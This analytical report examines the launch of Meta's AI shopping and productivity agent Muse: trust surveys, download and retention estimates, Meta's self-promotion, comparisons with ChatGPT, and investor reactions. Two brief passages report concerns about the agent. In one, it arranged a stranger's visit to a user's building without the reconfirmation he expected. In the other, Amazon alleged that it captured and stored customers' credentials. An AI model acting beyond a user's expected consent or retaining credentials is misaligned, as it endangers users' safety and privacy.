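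None of these questions describes Muse exactly, because the surveys measure willingness to hand over more control than Muse requires. A person who would refuse to let AI "handle transactions" might be happy to approve a total on the screen before Muse pays. Someone can also use Muse to compare prices without giving it a password.

### Why people installed Muse anyway

An app can lead the charts even if most people distrust its maker. The US has roughly 270 million adults, and the 8% who would trust Meta with a password amount to about 22 million people. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse had 5 million US downloads by 30 September, less than a quarter of that number, so every download could have come from someone in that group. The surveys are therefore consistent with Muse's chart position in September.

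This becomes less convincing later in the year. Muse had passed 20 million downloads by late November, according to *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026). Some of those downloads were outside the US, and some people installed the app on more than one device. Even so, for this to hold, Meta would have had to reach most of the Americans who trusted it and almost nobody else. It's much more likely that many people who installed Muse would have told Oppenheimer they didn't trust Meta with their passwords.

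These people may have installed the app without connecting their accounts. The holiday figures are consistent with this. At an average of $218 per order, Stripe's $20 million comes to about 92,000 orders over four days. Even if Muse had placed all of them, that would be fewer than one order for every 200 downloads. However, order counts can't show how many people connected an account, since some may have given Muse access to their email and calendar without ever letting it pay. Only Meta knows how many users have set up a Connector.

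In Visa's poll, 23% said they trusted AI with transactions, but agents placed less than 1% of online orders. If anything, people were slower to let agents pay than the surveys would suggest. This is evidence against the possibility that people say they distrust AI with their money but let it pay anyway. Part of the reason for the gap is that people who trust AI to handle payments don't necessarily have an agent that can do it.

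Distrust was a poor guide, though, to whose agent people would use:

| Company | Would trust its agent with passwords (Oppenheimer) | Share of agents' orders, 23–29 November (Forter) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 30% | 2% |
| Apple | 23% | None listed |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 16% | 20% |
| Meta | 8% | 53% |

Among the three companies with orders on Forter's list, the ranking by trust is the reverse of the ranking by orders. People who use shopping agents are a small and unusual group, and they may trust Meta more than the average person does. But the more important reason is probably that Google's agent could buy only from shops that supported its protocol, while Muse could attempt a purchase at almost any shop except Amazon.

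## Growth to 10 million downloads and what drove it, late September to October

Muse had about 5 million US downloads by the end of September and passed 10 million in mid-October. During those weeks, Meta devoted a large part of the advertising for its own products to Muse. The growth is fairly well documented, but it is much harder to tell how much of it came from the advertising.

### From 5 million to 10 million

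Muse reached 5 million downloads on 30 September, 22 days after its launch, according to a projection by Kara Lee, an analyst at Sensor Tower (Mendes, 2026, *Meta's Muse crosses 5 million downloads amid massive advertising push*). The true date may differ, but probably not by much. At the pace of late September, a 5% error in the total would move the date by about a day.

Muse passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days of its launch, that is, by 18 October. A slightly later Sensor Tower estimate, cited in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), gives 10.2 million in the US and 10.9 million worldwide.

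| US downloads | Period | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 million | 8 to 30 September | 22 | 227,000 |
| Second 5 million | 30 September to 18 October | 18 | 278,000 |

Muse gained its second 5 million downloads about a fifth faster than its first. The October daily average was also higher than the 208,000 to 250,000 downloads a day that the estimates imply for the last twelve days of September, so the slow first days after the launch don't fully explain the faster growth.

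Subtracting 5 million from the worldwide total of 10.9 million gives a higher rate, between 310,000 and 330,000 downloads a day, depending on whether the gap was 19 or 18 days. But the two totals probably cover different areas, because *Meta's Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days* (Mendes, 2026) describes the 5 million as US downloads, while the 10.9 million includes Canada. The US rate was probably below 300,000 a day.

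Downloads were therefore growing faster in October than in September, but two totals aren't enough to tell whether daily downloads were still rising by mid-October. Muse would also have gained about 5 million downloads if it had added 350,000 a day in the first half of the period and 200,000 a day in the second.

Muse lost first place on Apple's US chart on 19 October, after about a month at the top. 财联社 called the interruption brief, though Mendes reported that Muse was still in second place on the afternoon of 20 October. The drop could mean that Muse's downloads were slowing, or just that another app's downloads rose sharply for a day.

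A general rise in app downloads can't explain Muse's growth. People installed apps 37.6 billion times worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, only 0.1% more than a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by a Taiwanese news site (吳, 2026, *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*).

Bad publicity didn't stop the growth either. EconoTimes describes the case of Matt Robb, a Toronto man who had let Muse answer messages on Facebook Marketplace without asking him each time. Muse arranged for a buyer to pick up a keyboard, and Robb said he had expected it to ask for confirmation again before a stranger came to his building. David Singleton of Meta said the company's review had found no breach of its privacy controls.

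### The opening in Canada

Meta opened Muse in Canada between 11 September, when Sunil still described it as limited to the US, and 22 September, when Quintet reported that it ranked first on the Canadian chart. *推出22天下载突破500万！Muse“火爆”超过当年ChatGPT*, a report by 赵 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives 8 September as the launch date for both countries. This is almost certainly wrong, because Schenck (2026) wrote that day in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that access was opening first in the US.

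Canada's roughly 700,000 downloads equal one to two for every 100 people, compared with three for every 100 in the United States. The app's later release in Canada could explain much of this difference, since Canadians had between 26 and 37 of the 40 days to install it.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

Sensor Tower compared Muse with three competitors' apps. The 40-day figures below come from Mendes' October article, and the number of days each app took to reach 5 million downloads comes from the September article.

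| App | US downloads in the first 40 days | Days to reach 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | 10 million | 22 |
| ChatGPT | 3.7 million | 56 |
| Grok | 500,000 | 103 |
| Claude | 200,000 | 492 |

Muse was clearly the fastest of the four in the US, but the comparison with ChatGPT, which news reports repeated most often, makes its lead look larger than it was.

The main problem is that ChatGPT's figure covers only iPhones. OpenAI released the ChatGPT app for iPhone in May 2023 and for Android in late July, more than 60 days later, so Americans with Android phones could not install it during either the 40-day or 56-day period in the table. Muse was available on both from the first day.

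Sensor Tower's published totals don't separate Muse's iPhone and Android downloads. Muse would still be ahead of ChatGPT on the iPhone alone if more than 37% of its US downloads were on iPhones. That is very likely, given how common iPhones are in the US and how long Muse led Apple's chart, but its lead would be smaller than it appears in the table. If 60% of Muse's downloads were on iPhones, for example, it would have had 6 million iPhone downloads, about 1.6 times as many as ChatGPT.

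Apptopia's estimates avoid this problem because they cover only iOS. *The 1 Reason Why Meta's Muse Is No. 1 AI App* (Duprey, 2026) cites its estimates that in the first 12 days in the US and Canada, Muse had 1.8 million downloads and ChatGPT had 1.3 million. Muse's 38% lead was large but much smaller than the nearly threefold difference after 40 days. Muse may also have widened its lead on the iPhone as its downloads kept growing after the twelfth day.

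ChatGPT had also been available as a website since November 2022, almost six months before the app. This could have reduced app downloads, because many people already used ChatGPT in a browser and had no urgent need for an app. It could also have increased them, because millions of users already knew the product and might want it on their phones. By contrast, nobody outside Meta's tests had used Muse before 8 September.

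赵 instead argues that ChatGPT started more slowly because it was the first chatbot of its kind to reach a mass audience, and in November 2022 people were still getting used to the idea. This doesn't explain the difference in app downloads, because Sensor Tower's count has to begin with the app's release in May 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. A stronger argument is that far more people use AI in 2026 than in 2023, so any good AI app would probably get more downloads today.

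Worldwide, ChatGPT was ahead, with about 15 million downloads in its first 40 days compared with Muse's 10.9 million, according to Sensor Tower. OpenAI began opening the app to other countries about a week after its US release, while Muse was available only in the US and Canada. The US comparison is a better measure of interest in the two apps, as long as readers account for the missing Android phones.

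### The figure of 3.6 million in 11 days

ChatGPT is also reported to have had 3.6 million downloads in its first 11 days. If that counted only US downloads, it would contradict Sensor Tower's estimate of 3.7 million in 40 days. ChatGPT would have gained only 100,000 downloads in the next 29 days, or about 3,400 a day, and then more than 80,000 a day to reach 5 million on day 56.

Apptopia's estimate of 1.3 million downloads in 12 days fits Sensor Tower's much better. Together, the two estimates imply about 108,000 downloads a day for the first 12 days, then about 86,000 a day until day 40. Popular apps normally start strongly and then decline slowly like this.

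ChatGPT's 3.6 million downloads are most likely a worldwide figure, because they average about 330,000 a day, close to the average of 375,000 a day from Sensor Tower's total of 15 million over the first 40 days. The figure therefore isn't comparable with Muse's US downloads and doesn't show that ChatGPT grew faster in the US.

This doesn't resolve every conflict, because Appfigures' estimate of 2.3 million ChatGPT downloads in the first five days is also well above Apptopia's total for 12 days.

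### Other apps that grew as fast

Since Sensor Tower began tracking apps in October 2015, only 11 other apps have reached 10 million US downloads within 40 days. Most were games, and the exceptions were Threads and the streaming service Disney+. Threads was the most recent, in July 2023.

Only 23 apps had passed 5 million downloads in their first 22 days, according to *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026). 赵 names some that did so faster than Muse, including Disney+, HBO Max, Threads, Pokémon Go and Fortnite. Muse sped up after 5 million, but comparing this count with the one for 10 million suggests that about half of the apps that start this fast slow down too much to reach 10 million by the fortieth day.

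These lists put Muse among the most successful app launches of the past decade, but they combine very different products. People can enjoy a game within a minute of installing it, and Disney+ launched with films that people already wanted to watch. Reaching 10 million downloads may have been harder for Muse, which needs access to people's accounts before it can do much.

Threads, Disney+ and Muse each came from a company that already had a very large audience and could advertise the new app to it. The sample is small, but it suggests that apps other than games rarely grow this fast without such a company behind them.

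### How much Meta advertised Muse

Meta began promoting Muse heavily in mid-September. From 14 to 27 September, Muse received half of Meta's "daily house impressions", according to Sensor Tower data that 赵 reports. A house impression is one display of an ad that a company runs for its own product in its own space, such as a Muse ad between two Instagram posts. Half is a very large share for one new app, because Meta also has WhatsApp, its glasses and many other products to promote.

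Sensor Tower also published monthly estimates:

| | September | October, to about the 20th |
|---|---|---|
| Muse's share of Meta's advertising spending | 23% | 39% |
| Muse's rank among US brands by impressions | 73rd | 21st |

The shares refer to Meta's advertising in the US, as 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026), a report on a Japanese technology site, makes clear.

Muse's share of Meta's advertising rose from 23% in September to 39% in October, but the September figure includes the week before Muse launched on 8 September. Assuming Meta spent roughly the same amount on advertising every day, Muse's share after the launch was 30% if Meta advertised it evenly through the end of September. If nearly all the Muse advertising came after Meta increased it on 16 September, the share from then on was about 46%, and October's 39% would be a decrease.

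The house impressions support the second possibility. Muse's share of them was already 50% in late September. Muse also ranked among the top 15 US brands by impressions in those two weeks, compared with 21st in October. Its advertising probably didn't increase much in October and may have decreased slightly. Downloads came faster in October than in late September, but more advertising may not be the reason.

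### What "spending" means

The word "spending" suggests that Meta paid somebody. The 39% may refer mainly to payments to other companies, or it may include Muse's advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta runs without paying anybody.

Sensor Tower tracks advertising on Meta's apps. Its third-quarter estimates, which 吳 summarizes, attribute 22% of US digital advertising spending to Facebook and 21% to Instagram. It must also be able to identify Meta's house advertisements, since it estimated Muse's share of them. If the firm treats Meta like any other advertiser, it multiplies the impressions by a typical price and reports the result as spending.

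The September numbers fit this reading. If Muse had half of the house impressions for 14 days and none for the rest of the month, its average for September would be 23%, the same as the share of spending that Sensor Tower reports. This could be a coincidence, since Meta is unlikely to have stopped advertising Muse on 27 September.

The brand ranks fit less well, because the brand was in the top 15 over two weeks in September but only 73rd for the whole month. Two quiet weeks would lower its monthly rank, but probably not by so much unless many brands were very close together. The two-week rank may instead include house advertisements that the monthly ranks leave out, in which case the 39% may leave them out too.

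On balance, the 39% probably includes advertisements on Meta's own apps, but the published summaries don't settle it. The two readings have different consequences:

- If the figure includes house advertisements, much of the "spending" is an estimate of what the space would have cost another company. Suppose Meta shows 500 million Muse advertisements on Instagram at a typical price of $10 per thousand. Sensor Tower would record $5 million, although no money changed hands.
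- If it leaves them out, Meta paid other companies for the advertising in the 39%, and the promotion on Facebook and Instagram came on top of that. Total promotion would then be much larger than the figure suggests.

House advertising costs Meta whatever the next advertiser would have paid for the space. That cost is rising, as Duprey notes that Meta's average price per advertisement rose 12% in the second quarter. The cost appears as slightly lower revenue, not as a marketing expense, so even Meta's accounts would not show how much it gave up for Muse.

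EconoTimes points out that the shares don't establish a dollar amount, and 39% could be a small or large sum depending on Meta's total. Muse ranked 21st among brands in the US by impressions in October, which gives a better idea of the scale.

Each of these figures probably leaves out some of Meta's promotion. Meta can also add a menu button, send a notification or suggest Muse in WhatsApp. Such prompts may have brought in many users without counting as advertisements.

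### The argument that distribution explains the growth

Duprey makes the most direct case that Muse owes its success to Meta's reach, in an article whose headline says the app's rank "has nothing to do with if it's good". About 3.6 billion people open Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp every day. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to win each new user through marketing and word of mouth, while Meta can show its new app to people already using its other products. Duprey adds that Muse overtook ChatGPT even though its model performs worse than the best ones, so the quality of the AI can't be the reason.

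Meta's reach was surely a large advantage, but a smaller one than its 3.6 billion daily users suggest, because Muse was available only in the US and Canada, which together have about 380 million people. At most about a tenth of Meta's daily users could have installed the app, though that is still enough to reach nearly everyone who might want it.

Duprey also cites a 60% increase in daily users of Meta AI and its popularity in WhatsApp, but neither measures adoption of Muse. They show that people will use an assistant that Meta puts inside an app they already have, but persuading them to install a separate app and connect their accounts to it is harder.

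The Meta AI app is the best evidence that Meta's reach alone doesn't explain Muse's growth. Meta released that app in April 2025 and could promote it to the same audience, but it didn't reach 10 million US downloads in 40 days, since Threads was the last app to do so before Muse. Meta may have advertised Muse more heavily than Meta AI, which would weaken the comparison, but then the amount of advertising would explain the difference, not simply the size of the audience.

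The timing also suggests that many people wanted Muse. Sensor Tower counted 730,000 downloads in the first five days, before the heaviest advertising, a two-week period in which Muse took half of Meta's house impressions. Those downloads averaged 146,000 a day, well above the 92,000 a day that ChatGPT averaged in the US over its first 40 days. Duprey, however, presents the early downloads as a sign of Meta's head start. News coverage and smaller promotions probably contributed too.

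Some reviewers liked the product, too. In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026), a technology columnist who had mocked Meta's AI efforts for months, called Muse "pretty great". Siegler was praising the app, not the model behind it, and argued that a good product matters more now that several companies have strong models. This answers Duprey's point about performance, because a person who wants help with a parking ticket doesn't care how the model scores on a mathematics test. One columnist's opinion is weak evidence of what millions of people thought, though, and other testers had a worse experience.

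赵 attributes some of the growth to Muse's simple design, since earlier agents were mainly for developers and businesses. Muse also had few well-known competitors among simple consumer agents for most of the period in which it grew to 10 million downloads. OpenAI launched an agent platform called Dots, with its own cartoon avatars, on 29 September, but aimed it mainly at businesses. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it would open to consumers later.

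Sensor Tower estimates that people who installed Muse were also more likely to return to it than new users of competing apps were to return to theirs. Advertising probably explains this less well than it explains the installs, because it is less effective at making an app useful.

### A rough estimate of the effect of advertising

Downloads rose 73% on 16 September, when Meta stepped up its advertising. If the advertising caused the whole increase, it accounted for about 42% of that day's downloads (73 of every 173).

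Muse had roughly 1.3 million downloads by the evening of 15 September, and about 8.9 million of its 10.2 million US downloads came later. If advertising caused 42% of those later downloads, it accounted for about 3.7 million. Without them, Muse would still have had about 6.5 million US downloads, well ahead of ChatGPT's 3.7 million.

This estimate could easily be too high or too low. Other factors, such as favorable reviews, may have contributed to the jump, in which case advertising had a smaller effect. But interest in a new app usually fades after the first week or two. Without advertising, daily downloads might have fallen to half their mid-September level by October, in which case advertising accounted for much more than 42% of the later total. Advertising also helped Muse reach first place on the charts, where people who never saw an advertisement could find it.

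Advertising also depends on demand, because an app that nobody wants gets few downloads however often Meta advertises it. Most plausibly, many Americans were interested in an agent that was free and easy to set up, and they learned about it much sooner through Meta's advertising than they would have by word of mouth.

### Data that would separate advertising from demand

Meta could measure the effect of its advertising with the kind of experiment it already offers to companies that advertise on Facebook and Instagram. It would randomly choose 2 million US users and hide all Muse ads from half of them. Suppose that after a month 40,000 people in the group that could see the ads had installed Muse, compared with 25,000 in the other group. The ads would have caused 15,000 of the 40,000 installations, or about 38%.

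Counting the people who tapped an advertisement before installing the app is easier but less reliable. In the same example, 30,000 people might have tapped an advertisement before installing Muse, but half of them would have installed it anyway. The count would therefore make the advertising look twice as effective as it was.

Even the experiment would miss some of the effect, because people who never see an advertisement may hear about Muse from friends who did, or notice it at the top of the App Store. To include these indirect effects, Meta would have to advertise in some cities but not others and compare downloads per person.

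Outside firms have to judge the effect of advertising from changes over time. Sensor Tower estimates both downloads and ad impressions, so it could check whether the two rise and fall together. A match would be only weak evidence that the ads drove downloads, because Meta may advertise more when interest is already high. A sharp cut in advertising would be more informative. If Meta stopped advertising Muse for two weeks and downloads dropped by only a fifth, most people installing it then would have come for other reasons.

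Apple also tells developers how many downloads began with an App Store search and how many with a link in another app. A large share from searches would suggest that people had heard of Muse, possibly in an advertisement, and went looking for it. Meta has these numbers but has not published them.

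## How many people kept using Muse

About 2.5 million people used Muse on 16 October, five and a half weeks after its launch, according to a Sensor Tower estimate that EconoTimes reported. That was 15% more than a week earlier. Muse had roughly 10 million downloads by then, or about four for every person who used it that day. Some of the people who downloaded Muse but didn't use it that day had probably given up on it, while others just didn't need it.

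The figures available up to late October count different groups of people and come from different kinds of sources:

| Date | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 18 September | More than 600,000 daily users in the US | Probably an outside estimate |
| About 1 October | More than 3 million people a week giving Muse a prompt | Meta's internal data |
| About 1 October | More than 4 million people a week using Muse in some way | Meta's internal data |
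| 16 October | 2.5 million daily users | Outside estimate (Sensor Tower) |
| 21 October | More than 10 million people who had set up Muse, about 25% of them using it on a given day | Statement by Meta |

Meta's internal data and its public statements both come from the company's own records, but whoever showed the internal data to a reporter may have chosen figures as selectively as Meta does for investors.

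### Daily users in September and October

The figure of 600,000 daily users after 11 days is 24% of 2.5 million, the highest estimate of Muse's downloads by that date. The share was similar in October, but many of September's daily users had just installed the app. If Muse was gaining 320,000 downloads a day, about 280,000 of the 600,000 were returning users, or 13% of those who had installed it on an earlier day. The same calculation for 16 October gives about 22%.

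The share should have been higher in September, because people are most likely to open an app in the first days after installing it. The numbers fit better if Muse had only 2 million downloads by 18 September and was gaining 220,000 a day, because about 21% of earlier users would then have returned. So either the 600,000 is too low or, as the later download estimates also suggest, the 2.5 million is too high.

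Daily users roughly quadrupled over the next four weeks, but towards the end they grew more slowly than downloads. In the week to 16 October, Muse gained about 2 million downloads, which raised its total by about a quarter, but only about 330,000 daily users, or 16 for every 100 new downloads. This is normal for a growing app, since some new users only replace people who have stopped using it.

### Weekly users

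The two weekly figures come from internal data described in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The smaller figure counts people who gave Muse at least one prompt during the week, while the larger includes everyone who used it in any way.

About a million people therefore used Muse in a week without asking it for anything. Some may have opened the app, looked around and left. Others may have checked on a task they had set up earlier, such as watching the price of a flight. The data does not separate people who had barely started using Muse from those using it as Meta intended.

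Hutchinson saw the 3 million weekly users as a sign that Muse was keeping people's interest as well as attracting it. That is reasonable, but a weekly count for a three-week-old app includes many new users. Muse had roughly 1.6 million US downloads in the last week of September. If everyone who downloaded it that week gave it a prompt, the other 1.4 million users would equal about 41% of the 3.4 million downloads from earlier weeks.

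The true share could be higher, because some newcomers never entered a prompt. It could also be lower, because the 3 million probably includes people who used Muse only in WhatsApp or a browser and never downloaded the app.

### Retention after one and two weeks

Sensor Tower estimates that 30% of new US users returned to Muse seven days after installing it and 23% returned after 14 days. The averages for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were 19% and 16%. For 1,000 new users, this means:

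| People who return | Muse | Average of the three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 300 | 190 |
| After 14 days | 230 | 160 |
| Decrease from day 7 to day 14 | 23% | 16% |

Muse kept more of its new users than the rivals did on average, but its lead narrowed in the second week. It had 58% more returning users per 1,000 on day 7 and 44% more on day 14.

The other 700 people may not have stopped using Muse by day 7. Sensor Tower appears to count only people who open the app that day, so someone who uses it on days 6 and 8 would count as absent. If all 1,000 people used Muse on two random days a week, about 290 would open it on day 7, even though nobody had left. The count would be almost the same if 300 people used it every day and 700 had deleted it. The drop to 230 on day 14 suggests that some people left or began to use Muse less often, but it doesn't show how many.

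Sensor Tower's retention figures can be checked against its estimate of daily users. Retention usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple curve that passes through both of Muse's retention figures is s = 0.63 / t^0.38, where s is the share of people who open the app t days after installing it. The curve gives 30% for day 7, 23% for day 14 and 17% for day 30.

Applying this curve to the US downloads of each earlier day gives an estimate of how many people in the US used Muse on 16 October. About 280,000 would have installed it that day, 1.36 million would have returned after installing it earlier in October, and 910,000 would have returned after installing it in September. The total of 2.55 million is close to Sensor Tower's 2.5 million, so the firm's estimates of downloads, retention and daily use are consistent with one another. They could still be wrong, because the same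 panel probably produced both the retention and the daily figures, and any bias in it would affect both.

The curve also implies that the ratio of daily users to downloads should fall over time, even if later users are just as loyal as earlier ones, because the total will include more people who installed the app long ago. If Muse kept gaining 280,000 downloads a day, the ratio would be about 25% after 40 days and just under 20% after 80. A lower ratio later in the year would therefore not necessarily mean that people were losing interest.

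### The comparison with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok

Neither EconoTimes nor 男子ハック gives the period the rivals' figures cover. The figures could describe people who installed ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in the autumn of 2026, at the same time as Muse's users, or people who installed each app soon after its launch.

If the figures are from autumn 2026, they compare a new app with mature ones. Most Americans who were keen to have ChatGPT on their phones had installed it long before then, so those who installed it in 2026 were probably less interested on average, or were putting it on a second device. Muse was still attracting enthusiasts, who tend to return more often, and its retention could fall as it reached people less curious about agents.

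If the figures are from each app's launch, the four apps were equally new but differed in quality. ChatGPT's app came out in 2023 with a much weaker model than Muse had in 2026. ChatGPT users could also go back to the website they already knew, and app data would then count them as lost.

The launch figures for the smaller apps would also be very uncertain. Claude had 200,000 US downloads in its first 40 days, so a panel of 100,000 of the 250 million US smartphone owners would include about 80 people who had installed it. An estimate of 19% from 80 people has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Muse had 10 million downloads, so the same panel would include about 4,000 people who had installed it, and the margin would be less than 2 points.

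An average can also hide large differences between the three rivals. If seven-day retention was 13% for both Claude and Grok, an average of 19% would put ChatGPT at 31%, slightly ahead of Muse. Muse's retention was clearly good for a new AI app, but these figures do not show that it was better than ChatGPT's.

Sensor Tower's 14-day figure also can't include anyone who installed Muse after about 6 October, because its estimates appeared around 20 October. Many of these later users may have installed Muse because of an advertisement, and they may have been less likely to keep using it.

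### Meta's figure of 25%

On 21 October, Zuckerberg told analysts on Meta's third-quarter results call that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) and *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (Global News) both describe this as setting up an account. Setting up an account takes more effort than downloading an app, but it doesn't show that a person came back.

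Some of the ten million Muse accounts belong to people who set it up in a browser or WhatsApp and are not counted in the 10.9 million downloads. Dividing accounts by downloads gives more than 90%, which therefore probably overstates the share of people who installed Muse and went on to set it up.

Zuckerberg said on the call that about 25% of these 10 million people use Muse on any given day, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a slightly shortened Chinese translation made with the help of AI. The same 2.5 million people could be using it every day, or all 10 million could be using it a little less than two days a week. Osmonbekov's report that a quarter use Muse daily is a stronger claim, because it suggests that 2.5 million people have made it a daily habit.

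The true share is probably in between. Around the end of September, Muse had about 5 million US downloads, and more than 4 million people used it in a week. Even allowing for new users, far more than a quarter of the people who had tried Muse were using it at least occasionally.

Sensor Tower's estimate supports Meta's percentage. The 2.5 million daily users are 23% of 10.9 million downloads, but that download total is from a few days after 16 October. On 16 October the total was probably about 10.1 million, which makes the share 25%. This agreement is better evidence than the agreement between Sensor Tower's own estimates, because Meta has its own records and Sensor Tower works from outside data.

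The match is only approximate, though. Meta's percentage covers people who set up Muse anywhere, while Sensor Tower's estimate covers the phone app. Meta also rounded its numbers. If between 10 and 11 million people had set up Muse and the true share was between 22.5% and 27.5%, there could be 2.25 million to 3 million daily users.

Zuckerberg also compared Muse with Threads, saying "this is more than twice the level that Threads started at". In 东方财富网's translation, the remark follows the 25% figure and refers to retention. Osmonbekov quotes it directly after the 10 million figure, but it can't sensibly refer to the number of users, because Threads had 4.3 million US downloads on its first day and also passed 10 million within 40 days.

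In the English quotation, Zuckerberg appears to extend the comparison to other AI apps, as far as Meta could judge. Sensor Tower's figures show a smaller lead, about 1.6 times after seven days and 1.4 times after 14. Meta may be using a different measure, such as the share of all users active on a given day, and it did not publish the other apps' figures.

According to Zuckerberg, early users' retention also improved the longer they used Muse. This is true of most apps, because the least interested people leave first. By Sensor Tower's figures, the number of people returning fell by 700 per 1,000 in the first week but by only 70 in the second. Zuckerberg's claim that Muse Wonder had improved both activity and retention is more informative, though he gave no numbers. Meta calls Muse Wonder its first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. If he is right, people who joined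 later may have had a better reason to stay than those who joined in September.

### Shopping and the $200 average

Shopping was the most common use of Muse, Zuckerberg told the analysts. Reports differ on what he said about it:

- 东方财富网 has more than a quarter of Muse's users doing something related to shopping, with an average order above $200.
- Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a report on a Ukrainian news site, has more than a quarter of the engaged users who bought something through Muse averaging over $200.
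- Faisal's later article has shopping making up 25% of Muse's use.

Read literally, Сизов's version means that most buyers spent less than $200 on average. The third version describes a share of activity, not of people. The first version is the most likely, because Osmonbekov also reports an average purchase of over $200 without limiting it to a quarter of buyers. Forter's holiday-season average of $218 for agents' orders is also close to that figure.

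It is unclear which users the one-quarter share refers to. If it means everyone who had set up Muse, about 2.5 million people had shopped with it. If "engaged" users are those who use Muse on a given day, about 625,000 had.

Most of these people probably looked at products without buying through Muse. If 2.5 million people had each placed one $200 order, that would have been $500 million in six weeks, or nearly $12 million a day. Stripe recorded only $20 million in orders from all agents over the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, or $5 million a day, even though Muse then had about twice as many downloads. Even 625,000 people placing one $200 order each would have spent about $3 million a day.

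Stripe's total could leave out some spending, such as purchases where users typed in their own card details, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference. Muse normally pays through Link, which Stripe says more than a million businesses accept directly.

A typical purchase may also have cost much less than the $200 average. The average includes travel, according to 东方财富网's summary of the call, and a few flights can raise it a lot. For example, nine $60 orders and one $1,500 flight average $204, but their median, the middle price when orders are ranked by price, is $60. Meta has not published a median.

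### Email, calendars and bank accounts

Personal productivity was another popular use, including tasks that involve the user's email and calendar. People have to give Muse access to their accounts for these tasks, so at least some users had gone well beyond installing the app. Zuckerberg didn't say how many.

Сизов reports that Plaid, a company that links apps to people's bank accounts, told Meta it had never seen such activity through its Connector on any other service. This suggests that many people were willing to link a bank account, even though few people in the surveys trusted Meta with their passwords.

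But this is a partner's comment, passed on by Meta's chief executive, and "activity" may not mean the number of people. A modest number of Muse users could produce an unusual amount of traffic, because an agent that checks one customer's balance every hour sends Plaid 168 requests a week, while a budgeting app that checks once a day sends seven.

In *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’*, technology writer Heer (2026) doubted that most people have much for an agent to do. Heer's own to-do list consisted of things like watering plants, cleaning and household repairs, few of which software can help with. Heer added that people have been able to pay bills automatically for decades. Most tasks in two video demonstrations Heer watched involved buying something, and Muse still needed the user's confirmation.

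Heer's list is only one person's, but it may explain why someone would like Muse and still use it only occasionally. Searching for a flight or disputing a bill can take an hour, but most people don't do either every week. People are more likely to return every day for email and calendars, so Muse's daily use may depend more on how many people connect those than on how many shop with it.

### How often Muse completes a task

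None of these usage figures shows how often Muse does what people ask. In Visa's test of 22 personal agents, 57% of shopping trips ended well, which gives a rough idea of how agents perform in general but is not a success rate for Muse. The test also covered shopping for only three products, and an agent that struggles to choose a television may be good at adding a dinner to a calendar.

Retention is indirect evidence that Muse was useful, since people are unlikely to keep returning for weeks to an agent that always fails. Prompt counts are less informative, because someone may send five more prompts to fix a failed restaurant booking that would have needed only one if it had worked. That person counts as a weekly user either way.

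Meta could publish the share of each type of task that users confirm as finished. For purchases, it could also report how many of the orders people requested were completed, and how many of those they later returned or cancelled.

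## What investors expected and how Meta plans to earn money

Meta's shares rose 11.43% on Monday 21 September, the first full trading day after Muse reached first place on Apple's chart. *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent* (Dina, 2026) cites a *Forbes* estimate that this made Zuckerberg, who owns roughly 13% of the company, about $25 billion richer. That stake implies that Meta's value would have risen by about $190 billion. Apptopia estimated that Muse had 2.8 million downloads after 12 days, so the gain was about $68,000 per download and clearly reflected what investors thought Muse would become.

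### Why the shares jumped

That morning, Ken Gawrelski of the bank Wells Fargo raised his price target, the price he expects Meta's shares to reach, from $640 to $796. The old target was below Friday's closing price of about $665, so he had effectively been expecting a fall. He wrote that Meta "now has a story to tell" on AI, and saw a possible gain in subscriptions from heavy users. The new target probably helped move the share price that day.

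For much of the year, investors had questioned what Meta was getting for its AI spending. In April, the company forecast capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026 and reported its first fall in daily users, and its shares dropped 9% after hours. According to *Wall Street expects Meta's AI agent to shape into a new revenue*, a Reuters report published by KSL, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said that before Muse, investors had dismissed the idea that Meta could release a personal agent and had favored Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some of the $190 billion therefore probably reflected a reassessment of Meta's AI work in general rather than expected earnings from Muse.

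Chipmakers' shares also rose. AMD passed $1 trillion in market value for the first time, and Intel gained too. Muse's virtual machines need ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as the specialized chips that run the AI model. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading said investors saw Muse as good for CPU makers, whose products were already in short supply. Reuters credits Muse with starting the technology rally, so a general rise in the market probably doesn't explain Meta's gain.

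Meta's shares rose another 0.5% on Tuesday morning despite two security concerns. On Monday Amazon, which had blocked Muse from its store, said the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta also had to fix a security flaw in the Mac app within a day of the rally.

Analysts at JPMorgan thought Muse could become "the most widely used consumer AI application since ChatGPT", but said it was still early. They credited a product people wanted, Meta's reach and a free tier that made it easy to try. Of the 64 brokerages that cover Meta, 57 recommended buying the shares, but their median price target was $760, only 2.5% above Monday's close. Either some of those targets were out of date or the typical analyst thought most of the gain had already happened.

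### Forecasts of revenue

Three forecasts quantify these expectations. As described in news reports, Oppenheimer's is the most ambitious. Citi's appears in Sunil (2026), *Citi sees Meta’s Muse AI generating $27 billion in annual revenue*.

| | Oppenheimer (as reported) | Jefferies | Citi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $28 billion | $10.8 billion | More than $27 billion |
| Date | 2027 | End of 2027 | 2030 |
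| Total users | 1.9 billion (implied) | 1 billion | – |
| Share who pay | 6% | At least 3% | – |
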